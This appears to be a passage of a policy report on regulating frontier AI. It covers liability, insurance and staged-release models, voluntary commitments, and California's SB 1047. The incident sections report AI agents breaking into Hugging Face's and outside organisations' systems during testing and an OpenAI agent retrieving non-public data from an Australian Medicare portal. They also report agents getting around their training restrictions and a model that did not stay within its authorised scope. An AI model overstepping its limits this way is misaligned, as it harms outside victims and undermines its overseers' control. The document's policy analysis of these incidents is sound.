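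Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate that leads a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. With no competitors, the insurer would have no reason to underprice risks to win business. Because members would share losses, each would have reason to care about the others' safety. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover themselves. Trout thinks a broad mandate that also covered routine risks, but with low payout limits, would work less well.

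The insurer would still have to price disasters that have never happened. A mutual insurer owned by a few developers might also be unable to pay for a disaster whose damage far exceeded their combined assets, unless it found outside money. A requirement to buy insurance is also a mandate that applies before anyone gets hurt, so opponents of mandates cannot offer it as an alternative.

### Taxes, bans and learning from use

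*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares liability with taxes and bans. In its model, two technologies compete, and either might turn out to be harmful. People learn about the harm only by using the technologies. Research may make either one more valuable.

For example, suppose each research success adds 10 to a technology's value, and its use does 15 of harm. After one success, using it makes society worse off by 5. After two, society gains 5. Gans ranks the policies as follows, from worst to best:

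1. A ban on research. People keep using the harmful version, and nobody may improve it.
2. A ban on use. This stops the harm but also prevents people from using an improved version worth more than the harm it does.
3. A tax equal to the harm. Companies stop using the technology until a second success makes it worth paying the tax.
4. Liability. Companies also take into account harms that nobody has confirmed yet.

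In Gans's model, liability does at least as well as the tax because the government can tax only known harms. If the rival technology has a 30% chance of doing the same harm, it goes untaxed and attracts too many users. Under liability, its users would pay 4.5 on average. Even if their liability were capped at the 10 they gained from it, they would pay 3 on average.

The ranking holds when the technology could become valuable enough to outweigh its harm. Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger when the harm is too large to be outweighed. He also assumes that courts hold both the users and the makers of a technology liable, which they may not do in practice. His results are therefore a better argument against banning AI uses with moderate harms than against rules for catastrophic risk.

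Learning from use also affects how long to wait. Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society has to use AI to find out whether it is harmful. If everyone adopts it in the first of two periods and can stop if it proves harmful, the expected gain is:

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

Here b is the benefit in each period, µ is the chance that AI is harmful, d is the damage if it is, and δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. With b = 1, d = 3, µ = 40% and δ = 0.9, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second. Adoption is therefore worth trying, even though adopting AI for one period alone would bring an expected loss.

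If nobody could reverse the decision, society would expect to lose 0.2 in each period, or 0.38 in total after weighting. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so the argument for learning from use is weaker for downloadable models.

### A limited trial before full release

Liability encourages the right amount of care only if developers estimate the likely harm about correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues examine what happens when a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a product would earn its developer $50 million. The regulator expects it to do $100 million of harm to outsiders, but the developer expects only $20 million. The developer would release it even knowing it would have to pay for all the harm.

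A $100 million tax charged in advance would stop that release, but an optimistic developer would still test on too many people, because it expects good news from the trial and so overvalues the results. To correct this, the regulator would need to know what the developer really believed, but developers could cut their tax by pretending to be more worried than they were.

The authors' solution has two stages:

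1. The regulator permits full release if the expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harm. Otherwise it permits only a trial with a limited number of users.
2. The regulator uses what it has learned to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

The best number of trial users, m, is:

m = κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

N is the number of people who might eventually use the product, and κ is the number of trial users needed to be certain of learning about the risk. If the formula gives more than κ, the trial stops at κ. α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means small trials reveal more. Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the results, divided by the expected loss from each trial user.

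With N at 100 million, κ at 1 million, α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.01, the best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of producing useful information. If the expected harm per trial user doubled, the best trial would have only 62,500 users.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the limit on users applies whether the developer is optimistic or pessimistic. The policy also works when the developer could not pay for all the harm. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials since Britain's did so in 2015. Developers sometimes limit access voluntarily, as Anthropic did with the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

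The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and its result depends on trusting the regulator. The paper measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so if an overly fearful regulator blocked a good product, that would count as the right decision in the model.

They also assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This is plausible for misinformation, but a pathogen made by one trial user could spread to millions of people. If a release is irreversible, the regulator can only permit or forbid it at the start. Laboratory tests would be a safer way to look for such dangers than a public trial.

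Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risk. They therefore disagree with Gans mainly about the facts. Liability is a good substitute for approval if developers judge the danger correctly and can pay for the harm, but neither condition is safe to assume for catastrophes.

### When a rule applies to the wrong company

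A safety rule can also make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can happen when the rule applies only to the firms that build products on a model. Their model has one developer and one or more such firms, which act in this order:

1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
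3. The developer decides how safe to make its model.
4. The downstream firm decides how much safety to add.

Customers pay more for a safer product, so both companies normally have some reason to invest in safety. As a simple example, suppose there is one downstream firm, the product earns 4 for each unit of safety, the companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The following table shows how much safety each chooses to add.

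| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Model must reach 1.2 and product 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.56 | 3.31 |

With no rule, the developer invests because the downstream firm would add only 1 unit of safety by itself, and the finished product ends up above 1.8. Setting a minimum of 1.8 for the finished product makes it less safe. The developer now knows that the downstream firm must reach 1.8 even if it starts from nothing, so the developer stops investing and still collects half the revenue. The downstream firm provides all the safety and barely makes a profit.

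Minimum safety standards for both companies prevent this. The developer can't leave all the work to the downstream firm, and both earn more than they would with no rule, because each benefits from the other's extra safety. In an example with three downstream firms, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule that applies only to those firms makes two of their products less safe.

Tsoy's model shows no such effect, which Tsoy attributes partly to bargaining. Laufer and colleagues also include bargaining, but in their model the companies fix their shares before the developer does any safety work, so the developer can cut that work and keep the same share. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates its fee, so a less safe AI model would probably earn it less. Backfiring is therefore more likely when companies sign revenue-sharing deals before the developer builds the AI model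 than when they negotiate over a finished one.

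## Voluntary commitments, the incidents of 2026 and Australia's response

Some opponents object to any safety mandate, however well designed, because developers already promise to do most of what a law would require. The best available test of this claim is how well companies have kept those promises since 2023, and what they did in 2026 when their models broke into other people's systems.

### Promises and how companies kept them

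The Biden administration obtained the first promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more signed in September. The promises included testing models before release, partly with outside experts, and protecting the models' parameters from theft. In May 2024, sixteen companies made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

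Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies using a marking scheme based on their promises to the White House. They gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model parameters was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero in that category.

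Those zeros probably overstate the problem. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get no credit, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But the scores indicate that outsiders often could not tell whether the companies were keeping the promises they had made two years earlier.

A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

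This resembles the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, in which a leader who can see its rivals takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. Anthropic may well have acted in good faith, since a company that pauses alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a promise to pause is most useful in a close race, when a company has the most to lose by pausing. A law like California's, which lets developers rewrite their own frameworks, would not have prevented the change.

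### Break-ins during testing

The incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software and websites on their own. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. From 11 to 13 July, many of OpenAI's agents accessed its systems without authorisation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The research organisation METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had taken part in the attack.

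Other developers had similar accidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations going back to April. By the end of September it had reported four such cases, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The victims were outsiders, so these were non-product accidents in Trout's terms, the kind that market incentives do least to prevent.

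The developers were also testing these models, not selling them. Many proposed duties, such as publishing a risk assessment or obtaining approval, begin when a company releases a model. A law with only such duties would not have applied to these incidents. To prevent similar incidents, a government would have to regulate what companies do with models internally.

### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily slowed down. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

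OpenAI paused again in September, after another agent got around its restrictions during training. This broader pause covered training, evaluation and the use of software tools by its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

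Opponents of mandates can reasonably cite these decisions. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and the companies did it while competing hard with each other. In the mathematical model of the race, no team would have delayed alone.

However, the companies paused after the break-ins, when they were already facing bad publicity and official attention. They also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI needed a second, broader pause within weeks of ending the first, so its judgement about when it was safe to resume was not very reliable. An outside regulator might have judged no better, but it would have had less to gain from resuming early.

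### The White House Accord

The Trump administration responded with another set of promises. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for government testing before release. On 29 September, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which made promises to the White House in 2023, did not sign.

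The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
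3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that someone fixes the problems they find.

This is more specific about who inside a company is responsible than the 2023 promises were. It is weaker than the Seoul promises in one important way, because none of the four layers commits a company to stop if it cannot control a risk. They also do not commit a company to tell the victim or a government when a model breaks into someone's systems.

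President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, 2026, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*). The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the text sets no date. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said that the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

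The best case for the agreement comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Its *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public promises may be enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then did not have one. Companies would remain free to choose their own auditors and change their methods as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

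This would work for a promise that is easy to check, such as hiring an auditor, but much less well for the promise of "robust" controls. The text does not define "robust", so a company could defend almost any set of controls as sufficient. The Cato Institute raises this problem too. It adds that a new developer who never signed would have broken no promise, and that the government's powers are so unclear that officials could punish companies with little justification. The last point is a libertarian argument for a statute, since a good statute would also limit what officials can do.

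The agreement also names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a clean audit may mean different things at different companies. The meetings at which companies plan to agree on standards may create legal trouble too, because agreements between competitors can violate antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Companies would face less of this risk if a government set the standards.

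Officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. None of the listed deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings. Without publication, customers and researchers would have to take the companies' word for the results, which was also the problem with the 2023 promises.

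### The Medicare portal

Australia drew the opposite conclusion from an incident that did little direct damage. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. It gained access to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

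In November, a minister released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who knew about the incident and when. The following dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
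| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

The public learned about it in late September. OpenAI had known for about four weeks when it told the agency by writing to a general inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story. The meeting doesn't show that Altman knew about the incident, but OpenAI clearly had better ways to reach the government than a tip-off address.

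If Australia had required companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, the period California allows, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. This assumes that the law counted the incident as reportable. Australian officials rated its impact as low, and a law that required reports only about deaths or very large losses would not have covered it.

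A reporting deadline would also not have shortened the first 54 days, which were most of the delay. OpenAI found the incident only when it went back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To shorten that period, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they work.

The government caused some of the delay. Staff took about a day and a half to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The portal was also old and had a weakness that a human attacker might have found. The government has since ordered a survey of its systems for similar problems, due by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

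The documents also show that requiring companies to report incidents to the government would not necessarily inform the public. While officials were investigating, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". There can be good reasons for this, such as fixing a weakness before attackers hear of it, but a government may also find an incident as embarrassing as the company does.

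### What Australia plans to require

The government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* gives the subject as the government's own arrangements for "an AI-driven cyber incident". On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published them but not the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

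Some of the recommendations concern AI companies directly. The reviewers wanted the government to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what a model's developer or user intended) and cyber incidents involving agents, both by set deadlines. They also wanted it to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and to consider changing the criminal law.

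Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* describes one option, a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from doing harm. Criminal law usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access. The new offence would avoid this problem because it would depend on whether the company took enough care.

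The Medicare access itself has led to no prosecution. The repost on Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not prove that the access was lawful, since the question has not been tested in court.

On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate six duties for developers of frontier models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them. Companies would have to:

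1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of their models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The first duty is the most relevant to the Medicare incident, because it would apply to models that a company uses only internally. The fourth duty would make it illegal to wait four weeks, if "rapidly" is taken to mean less than four weeks.

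The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not said which companies would count as frontier developers, or whether it will define them by compute, capability or revenue. It has also not yet defined "serious risk" or "incident", set the penalties or a start date, or said how much of a company's confidential material an evaluator could see.

A parliamentary committee has made more detailed proposals. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises its final report, which has 46 recommendations. The committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. It also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report, though regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

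There is a decent argument for that protection. Suppose a company discovers an incident that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding on their own. The fine is $10 million if the company reports the incident, and $50 million if it hides the incident and gets caught. Hiding it costs $5 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. To change that, the government could raise the fine for hiding incidents above $100 million, or stop fining companies on the basis of their own reports.

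The Medicare case suggests that outsiders do often miss such incidents, since Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI. However, a company would have less reason to prevent an incident if reporting it brought no penalty. The committee's version partly addresses this by letting regulators use other evidence, but if the company's report is the only evidence, the company would in practice face no penalty.

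### Enforcing duties on foreign companies

Australia has no leading frontier developer, so its law would apply mainly to companies that train their models abroad. In a joint statement quoted by iTnews, the ministers said they intend to cover every frontier company that wishes to "operate in Australia". The ministers' main leverage is therefore access to Australian customers.

This leverage extends only to developers that do business in Australia. The law would cover OpenAI for that reason, but the Medicare agent was not a product that OpenAI was selling to Australians, and it could have reached the portal from anywhere. A developer with no Australian customers could have caused the same incident and been beyond the regulator's reach, as could a developer that gives its model away for download and has no office or sales in Australia.

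Fines are also harder to collect from a company whose money is elsewhere. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so the regulator would depend on the company's Australian assets or its wish to keep selling in Australia. A very large fine might lead the company to leave instead. If Australia copied the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, a company with $50 billion in annual sales could owe $1.5 billion. If 1% of those sales came from Australia, the fine would equal three years of its Australian revenue.

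Evaluation is the easier part to arrange. The committee suggests that companies training models overseas could satisfy the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not need its own staff in San Francisco. But those institutes may not have the power to compel access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such a legal power among the gaps in British law. If Australia relied on an institute that needs the developer's consent to test a model, the developer could still refuse the evaluation that Australia had made mandatory.

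The risk that companies withdraw is real but probably small for the six duties as announced. The duties resemble what the companies already have to do in Europe and California, so complying in one more country should add fairly little cost. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, OpenAI and Anthropic also told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting is currently at their discretion. They would be unlikely to welcome such a law if they planned to leave over it.

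Unusual requirements carry more risk. Resident evaluators with access to everything could be expensive if every country wanted its own, and the threat of prison for executives could discourage companies from building the data centres that the government wants in Australia. A company could also respond without leaving, for instance by releasing its newest models in Australia some months late. Australians would then lose some of the benefits of those models, including help in defending their own computer systems.

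Australia could lose access to advanced AI even if it passed no law. The parliamentary committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access, even when the supplier is in a friendly country. Its suggested remedies include helping Australians adapt models whose parameters are publicly available. This would weaken a supplier's threat to withdraw, but Australia would rely more on models that no developer can recall.

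### What supporters and opponents conclude

Supporters of mandates conclude that the companies' promises failed when they were most needed. The developers did not prevent the break-ins, and Australia waited four weeks for news that OpenAI already had. The House of Commons committee adds the economic argument that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it, and says the incidents damaged that trust. The committee therefore wants better controls on how companies use models internally, mandatory reporting of incidents and a power to stop dangerous activity.

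Opponents point out that OpenAI found the Medicare incident itself and reported it, though the law did not require it to. The known harm was modest, and the prime minister called the incident minor. Opponents can also argue that regulators can still use existing law. The FTC, for example, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, as Baker Botts reports.

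The supporters have the stronger argument on reporting. A company decides whether to disclose an incident when disclosure is most embarrassing, and the victim may have no other way to find out. A reporting duty costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the two companies most involved say they would accept one. Governments can also infer little from good behaviour by OpenAI or Anthropic about how the next developer would behave.

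The incidents are much weaker evidence for requiring a government's approval before release, because most of the harm came from unreleased models. They are also little evidence that catastrophic risk is either high or low. A model that enters a statistics portal without permission is a minor case of loss of control, but much more would have to go wrong for a model to cause mass casualties.

No one can estimate from these cases how common such incidents are, because the public knows only about those that a victim noticed or a company chose to disclose. A developer with no reported incidents may have safer models, or it may not have looked very hard for incidents.

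## California's SB 1047: mandatory safety plans with liability

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener with most of the duties that Australia is now planning two years later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint. Eight members of Congress urged a veto.

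### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on extra data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

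The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but the definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

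Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

1. Protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers.
2. Be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control.
3. Write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had complied.
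4. Put senior staff in charge of the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, add appropriate safeguards, and keep records that would let others repeat its tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would have made this judgement itself, without needing a licence, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court to overrule it.

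From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting without a user's request. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August 2026, so this deadline would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before it told Australia. But the incident report would have gone to California, and the bill counted only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that entering a statistics portal did not qualify.

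### Reasonable care and penalties

Most of the duties required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Comparing developers would have helped to identify one that was less careful than the rest, but not if they were all careless.

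The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing had cost $200 million, the first fine would have been at most $20 million. That is small compared with $500 million of damage, but the attorney general could also seek compensation, punitive damages and an injunction.

The bill also addressed one way a developer could become judgment-proof: putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts could have made the rest of the corporate group pay if it had set up the subsidiary unreasonably to avoid liability. However, the bill did not require insurance, so a disaster that bankrupted the whole group would still have left victims unpaid.

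### How the amendments weakened it

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless the legislature changed it substantially. It objected to the state enforcing detailed standards before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It wanted companies to write their own plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The legislature adopted many of these suggestions in August. The table below compares the two versions, using the enrolled text and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and presents the changes favourably.

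| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| False statements of compliance | Perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, supervised by a nine-member board |
| Specific tests | Described before training | Recorded before release |
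| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |

The last two changes made the bill stricter. The others weakened it, and the limit on fines probably mattered most. A developer with a careless plan would have faced no fine until harm occurred or was imminent. The attorney general could still seek a court order earlier, but the bill now relied more on liability, which is a weak deterrent against catastrophes.

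Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain of this. It had sought a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents but did not get it. California later adopted that deadline in SB 53. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems after the amendments.

### Whether developers can foresee misuse

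Opponents argued that a developer cannot know what people will do with its model. The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that developers could not predict "every possible use", a passage Marcus quotes in his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*.

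The bill did not require a guarantee, and Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that even the earlier text said reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Anthropic explained why an AI developer should have more responsibility than the maker of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. The laptop's maker has no realistic way to prevent this, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

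This reply works well for known dangers, such as help with growing a pathogen, because a developer can test for them. How much testing would have been reasonable is less clear. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that no standardised tests existed to show whether a model could cause critical harm, and that the bill relied on official guidance that did not exist. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the federal standards agency, NIST, had just published a detailed draft, and that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act. Both had a point, since a draft is better than nothing but would have given a court little settled practice to follow.

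### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot shut down those copies. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing such models because they would be liable for other people's misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) read the bill's text at the time as requiring a shutdown switch even for models that the developer no longer controlled.

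Wiener replied that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The final text supports him, because it limits a shutdown to models "controlled by a developer".

The objection about liability is stronger. The bill required developers to assess the dangers of modified copies as well as the original, and they could not correct a mistake in an open-weight model after releasing it. Reasonable care would therefore have required more caution before release. That caution could have hurt the small companies that build on open-weight models and the researchers who use them to study safety. But if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, its developer should be more careful about releasing it in a form that can't be withdrawn.

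The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a modified version of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but people can remove a model's safeguards for far less. A court might still have held the developer responsible if the original model had materially enabled the harm.

No open-weight model available at the time would have been covered. Wiener wrote in an earlier letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations.

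### Start-ups and companies leaving the state

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, since many had already raised more than that to train models. But a start-up can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The firm's argument was stronger for companies that modify other developers' models, because the bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change.

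The coalition had the opposite worry, that the threshold would cover too few models as computing became cheaper. If a developer spent $120 million on training and computing prices then fell by 30% in a year, a rival could repeat the same training for $84 million and have no duties. The cost threshold thus protected start-ups well, but only by treating equally capable models differently.

OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California, according to Fortune (2024). Wiener called this a "tired argument", saying the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that this was not in the bill. It is not in the final text either, so the courts would have had to decide which out-of-state developers the law covered.

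### Regulating models or uses

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in TIME that legislators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He noted that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes more sense to have rules for each product than for motors. In a written statement to the US Senate, he compared regulating large models to regulating powerful motors, and pointed out that even a small motor can be dangerous in the wrong device.

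An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, treats this as a genuine disagreement, unlike some of the claims about the bill. Newsom partly shared Ng's view. In his veto message, he complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Rules on how AI is used work well when the user is a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can find and which has reason to obey. They work much less well against someone trying to make a biological weapon, which is already a crime. Andreessen Horowitz cited such criminal laws as evidence that the bill was unnecessary, but a person willing to commit mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by one more law. The developer is better placed to prevent the crime because it can make the model refuse to help.

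The break-ins of 2026 are another problem for Ng's argument, because no customer chose a dangerous application and the models caused the harm while their developers were testing them. SB 1047 would have covered such testing only partly. Its security and shutdown duties applied from the start of training, but its ban on unreasonably risky use exempted training and reasonable evaluation.

Legislators can regulate both AI models and their uses. Wiener pointed to separate California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and election advertising. Regulating models is justified mainly where regulating users would not work, and SB 1047's definition of critical harm stayed fairly close to those cases.

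### The veto and model size

Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote.

He was right that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini was small but very good at mathematics, although that does not make a model dangerous. From 2027, a state agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold, but the $100 million cost minimum would have remained and risen with inflation, so cheaper models would have stayed exempt however dangerous they were.

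But this is a reason to add small models to the bill, not to exempt large ones. The veto left both unregulated. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

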